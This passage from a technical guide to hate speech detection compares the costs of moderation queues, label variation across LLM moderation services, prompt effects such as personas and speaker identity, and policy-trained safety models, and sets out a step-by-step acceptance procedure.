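The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets than at labelling them. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. If 0.29% of all tweets are hateful, which is the average rate, moderators who read only that top 3.2% would find that about one in 22 is hateful.

On a hypothetical forum with 100,000 posts a day and the same rates, the top 3.2% is 3,200 posts. At 100 short posts an hour, reading them takes 32 hours, or four moderators working eight-hour shifts. They would find about 145 of the 290 hateful posts. At $20 an hour, this costs about $234,000 a year, or three times as much if three people read each post.

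Tonneau and colleagues simulated such a queue for Twitter, with three moderators reading each tweet. They ranked tweets by the hate score multiplied by the logarithm of early engagement, so that moderators would see popular posts first. With the number of moderators the company reported, review would have prevented 24.5% of engagement with hate, on average across six languages. Preventing 80% would have cost 1.3% of annual revenue for English and 7.9% for all eight languages. With one moderator per tweet, the cost for all eight languages falls to 2.6%. For comparison, the highest fine under the UK's Online Safety Act is 10% of global turnover.

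Catching 80% of the hateful tweets would have cost 16.6% of revenue, about twice as much as preventing 80% of the engagement with them. This is because 67% of hateful tweets got no reaction in their first ten minutes, while 11% got four fifths of all reactions. A platform that mainly wants to reduce how many people see hate can therefore use a much shorter queue.

The estimates count only wages and assume that reviewers make no mistakes. They also use the same ten minutes of engagement to rank the tweets and to measure what review prevents. In practice, reviewers would have to act before people react to a post, so review would probably prevent less.

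### The same post, different labels

A detector can pass a test on local posts and still give labels that depend on the choice of model or on irrelevant details in the prompt. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems: the OpenAI and Mistral moderation services, Perspective and four large language models. The researchers used templates to build more than 950,000 hostile sentences, each about one of 125 groups, and gave the language models no definition of hate speech. The average score ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's service, which runs on a model of about 8 billion parameters.

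Different averages don't necessarily lead to different labels, because each system can have its own cutoff. Fasching and Lelkes inferred a cutoff of about 0.40 for OpenAI's service and 0.63 for Mistral's. But the systems also differed in how much the target affected the score. OpenAI's service gave attacks on Christians an average of 0.81 and the same attacks on "woke people" 0.42, while Mistral's gave them 0.97 and 0.94. OpenAI's service better matches a policy that doesn't protect political views, and no change of cutoff would make Mistral's match it.

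The systems' scores differed most for friendly sentences with a slur, such as "All [slur] are great people". For slurs against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored these sentences from 0.86 to 1.00, and OpenAI's service scored them from 0.02 to 0.14. The example prompt doesn't settle this case either. The slur meets the insult rule, but a model could reasonably decide that the writer means no hostility, so the sentence doesn't meet the context rule. A developer has to specify in the prompt which rule takes priority. Fasching and Lelkes didn't test whether a written definition makes the systems' scores more similar.

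**Naming the speaker.** Adding the speaker's identity to the prompt might help a model recognise reclaimed slurs, but it also affects how the model labels other posts. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) put a phrase such as "The Indian person said" in front of 3,000 sentences, 600 of them hateful, and counted how many labels changed. They did this for five ethnicities.

| Model | Labels changed when the prompt names the ethnicity | Labels changed when the text is in dialect |
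|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% to 24.0% | 12.1% to 15.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.0% to 3.7% | 8.9% to 12.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.8% to 2.3% | 7.7% to 10.7% |

The added phrase also turns the sentence into a quotation, which is a legitimate reason to change a label. The study had no control with "A person said", so it can't completely separate the effect of the quotation from the effect of the ethnicity. But the quotation is the same for every ethnicity, and Llama 3 8B changed 24.0% of its labels for African-American speakers and 12.4% for Singaporean ones, so that difference must come from the ethnicity.

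The dialect results are less reliable because Llama 3 8B rewrote the sentences itself. About 2.5% of the rewritten texts were refusals, and some others changed the meaning. In one, a wish to shoot children became a wish for a "good ol' fashioned British bashing".

A developer who wants to include the speaker's identity in the prompt should first run the same posts with and without it. Only the labels of posts with reclaimed slurs should change. If other labels change too, it is safer to leave the identity out and send posts with slurs to moderators.

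Many prompts begin by giving the model a persona. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters by giving four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters each of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types, keeping the question the same and randomness off.

Qwen2.5 7B was tested with different personas on about 20,000 tweets that annotators had labelled hateful or offensive. Its answers with the ENFP and ESFP personas differed on 63% of the tweets, although these Myers-Briggs types differ in only one of four traits. Other pairs of personas disagreed on as few as 8%. With the ESFP persona, the model always gave "yes" a higher probability than "no", so it flagged every tweet. Most of the disagreement therefore looks like a shift in the threshold for flagging a tweet, although a persona could also change which tweets the model ranks highest.

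Yuan and colleagues also asked 293 students and staff to label 20 posts. The share of posts they called hate speech also varied by personality type, reaching 67.5% for one type, but it varied much less than the model's labels did. A moderation prompt wouldn't normally assign a personality type, but "You are an expert in hate speech detection" and "You are a fair community moderator" are also personas. A developer should treat such a line as part of the detector and set the cutoff again whenever it changes.

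### Choosing for a given budget

A developer with one graphics card can choose among an ordinary model with a criteria prompt, the same model with a checklist, a classifier fine-tuned on labelled posts, and a safety model trained to follow written policies. Chakrabarti and colleagues compared some of these on ETHOS. The last two columns below are calculated from their precision and recall, assuming that the full dataset was used and that 1% of posts on the platform are hateful.

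| Model | F1 on ETHOS | Recall | False positive rate | Flags that are right at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary model | 0.74 | 92% | 43% | 2% |
| CoPE-A 9B, trained to follow policies | 0.84 | 88% | 17% | 5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B, fixed categories | 0.82 | 82% | 14% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, fixed categories | 0.83 | 79% | 9% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 78% | 6% | 12% |

CoPE-A, the trained 9-billion-parameter model, was clearly better at following a policy than the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model. It has the same F1 as GPT-4o, but on a real platform GPT-4o's flags would be right more than twice as often as CoPE-A's. ETHOS comments are often borderline, so all of these false positive rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary posts.

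Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, the model card for the successor to CoPE-A, reports a May 2026 test in which every model received the same hate speech policies.

| Model | Parameters | Trained to follow a written policy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoPE-B | 25.2 billion, 3.8 billion active at a time | Yes | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 4 26B, on which CoPE-B is based | Same | No | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
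| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 20 billion | Yes | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| CoPE-A | 9 billion | Yes | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | No, fixed categories | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | No, fixed categories | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.68 |

Zentropi sells tools for its own models and built the test from its own data, so a rival's test might rank the models differently. Even on this test, the special training added only one point of F1 for hate speech over the ordinary Gemma model, though it made a larger difference for other topics, such as insults between users. CoPE-A scored 0.91 on the company's earlier hate speech test and 0.81 on this one, so scores depend on the test as well as the model.

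Only CoPE-A and ShieldGemma are small in the sense used here. CoPE-B runs about as fast as a 4-billion-parameter model but needs a GPU with 80 GB of memory. gpt-oss-safeguard also comes in a 120-billion-parameter version, according to *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper on a competing safety model. IBM's Granite Guardian also accepts written policies and has versions based on models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but neither comparison includes it.

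Chakrabarti and colleagues kept criteria about the writer's intentions out of the training policies because people can't apply them consistently. This limits policy-trained models on the context criterion, "the writer means the hostility," which may work better as a list of visible signs, such as quotation marks followed by disagreement.

High published scores for fine-tuned classifiers call for the same caution. Abusaqer, Saquer and Shatnawi (2025), in *Efficient Hate Speech Detection*, trained 38 models, and RoBERTa reached 91.5% accuracy on 48,049 posts. CatBoost, which needs far less computing power and no graphics card, reached 88.6%. But 58% of those posts count as hateful, partly because the researchers included offensive tweets and plain insults in the hateful class. A classifier trained on these labels learns to flag rudeness, the same error that filled the top of the Twitter rankings.

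| Option | Labelled posts needed | Model calls per post | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria prompt | A few hundred, to set the cutoff | 1 | The rules still change, or the team wants a quick trial |
| Checklist | Thousands for the tree in published tests, which can come from public datasets | 10 | Moderators need to see which criteria a post met |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Several hundred or more from the platform | 1, on a much smaller model | The rules are stable and the volume is high |
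| Policy-trained model | A few hundred, to set the cutoff | 1 | The policy is precise and the card is large enough |

If the only labelled posts are those in the test sample, a policy-trained 9-billion-parameter model is the best first choice, and the baseline it has to beat is an ordinary model with a criteria prompt. The checklist's cost alone makes it hard to justify. Fine-tuning usually works best on posts like its training data but can lose that advantage on other posts.

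A platform can also combine these options. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers with high recall to pick out content about topics such as self-harm, and a slower reasoning model to judge that content. ROOST, an organisation that supports open safety tools, notes that reasoning models can write hundreds of tokens per decision, which makes them expensive to run on every post. A small platform could do the same by putting a cheap classifier in front of a prompted model. Each stage misses some hate speech, so if the first catches 95% of it and the second catches 90% of what the first passes on, together they catch about 86%.

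### An acceptance procedure

Before testing, the team should write down what will happen to flagged posts and what result would be good enough. A detector with a precision of 5% can be useful for ordering a review queue, but not for deleting posts.

1. **Label a local sample.** Two people label the same posts independently and discuss their disagreements until the policy is clear. Chakrabarti and colleagues add a useful check, which is to have a model rewrite the policy in different words, label posts with both versions, and read only the posts whose labels differ. They revised their policies until the two versions agreed with an F1 above 0.9.

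At the Twitter rate, 10,000 random posts contain only 29 hateful ones, so it is better to sample heavily from the detector's top scores and lightly from the rest, then scale up the counts. If 60 of 1,000 posts sampled from the top 5,000 are hateful, and 1 of 1,000 sampled from the other 95,000, the estimates are 300 and 95 hateful posts, and the top group contains about 76% of the total. But finding one hateful post in 1,000 is consistent with anything from 2 to about 530 hateful posts in the lower group, so the top group's true share could be as low as 36%. Only labeling more posts from the lower group can narrow this range.

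2. **Set the threshold.** Half of the sample serves to choose the cutoff and the other half to report the result. For a review queue, the number of posts that moderators can read each day determines the cutoff. For automatic removal, the cutoff should come from precision alone. If 60 flags above it, drawn at random, all turn out to be right, the error rate there is probably below 5%.

3. **Check errors by group and by type.** The false positive rate should be similar for posts that mention different groups. Detecting a difference between 5% and 10% takes roughly 430 harmless posts per group, so small teams may have to swap group names in the same sentences instead. Plain insults, quotations and reclaimed slurs each need their own count.

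4. **Test coded terms separately.** Dog whistles are too rare to show up in the main sample, so the team needs the separate set of coded, ordinary and critical uses. If the detector can't tell these apart, posts with glossary terms should go to a person.

5. **Send uncertain cases to people.** Scores near the cutoff are the obvious choice, but on implicit hate, confidence was only a weak guide to which answers were wrong. Moderators should therefore also see posts that change label under the reworded policy, and posts of any type that failed step 3. They need a random handful of unflagged posts as well, because no one appeals against hate that the detector missed.

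6. **Repeat on a schedule.** A new model version, a changed prompt or a changed policy calls for a full test. Zentropi warns its own customers that cutoffs for CoPE-A don't carry over to CoPE-B, which is more confident on average. Even if nothing changes, a new sample every few months will catch new slang. Rerunning the old sample alongside it shows whether a drop in the score comes from the detector or from the posts.
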